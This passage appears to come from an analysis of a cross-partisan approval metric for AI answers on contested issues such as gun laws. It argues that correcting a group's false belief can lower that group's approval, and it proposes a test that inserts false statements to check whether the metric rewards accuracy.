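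Correcting an error can lower both scores. Suppose a group opposes a gun law partly because of a false belief about what it says. If the answer states the group's view and then points out the mistake, some members may feel less well represented and approve of the answer less. The group's average might fall from 4.1 to 3.7, so that it no longer counts as covered, and the minimum would also fall if this group was already the least satisfied. Andrew Hall, one of Westwood's co-authors, made a similar point about slant when he told Harrison that the answers users see as neutral may differ from the correct ones. His team planned to test questions with clear factual answers, and he thought that just sounding like someone who reports the facts might come across as biased.

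Researchers could test the claim about accuracy with a small change to PARETO's method. They could write three more versions of one balanced answer on each issue, each with one false statement. The first false statement would favour one side, the second would favour the other, and the third would be something that most people on both sides believe. If approval from both sides rewards accuracy, all three versions should have a lower minimum than the original. The third version is the hardest test because neither side has a motive to object.
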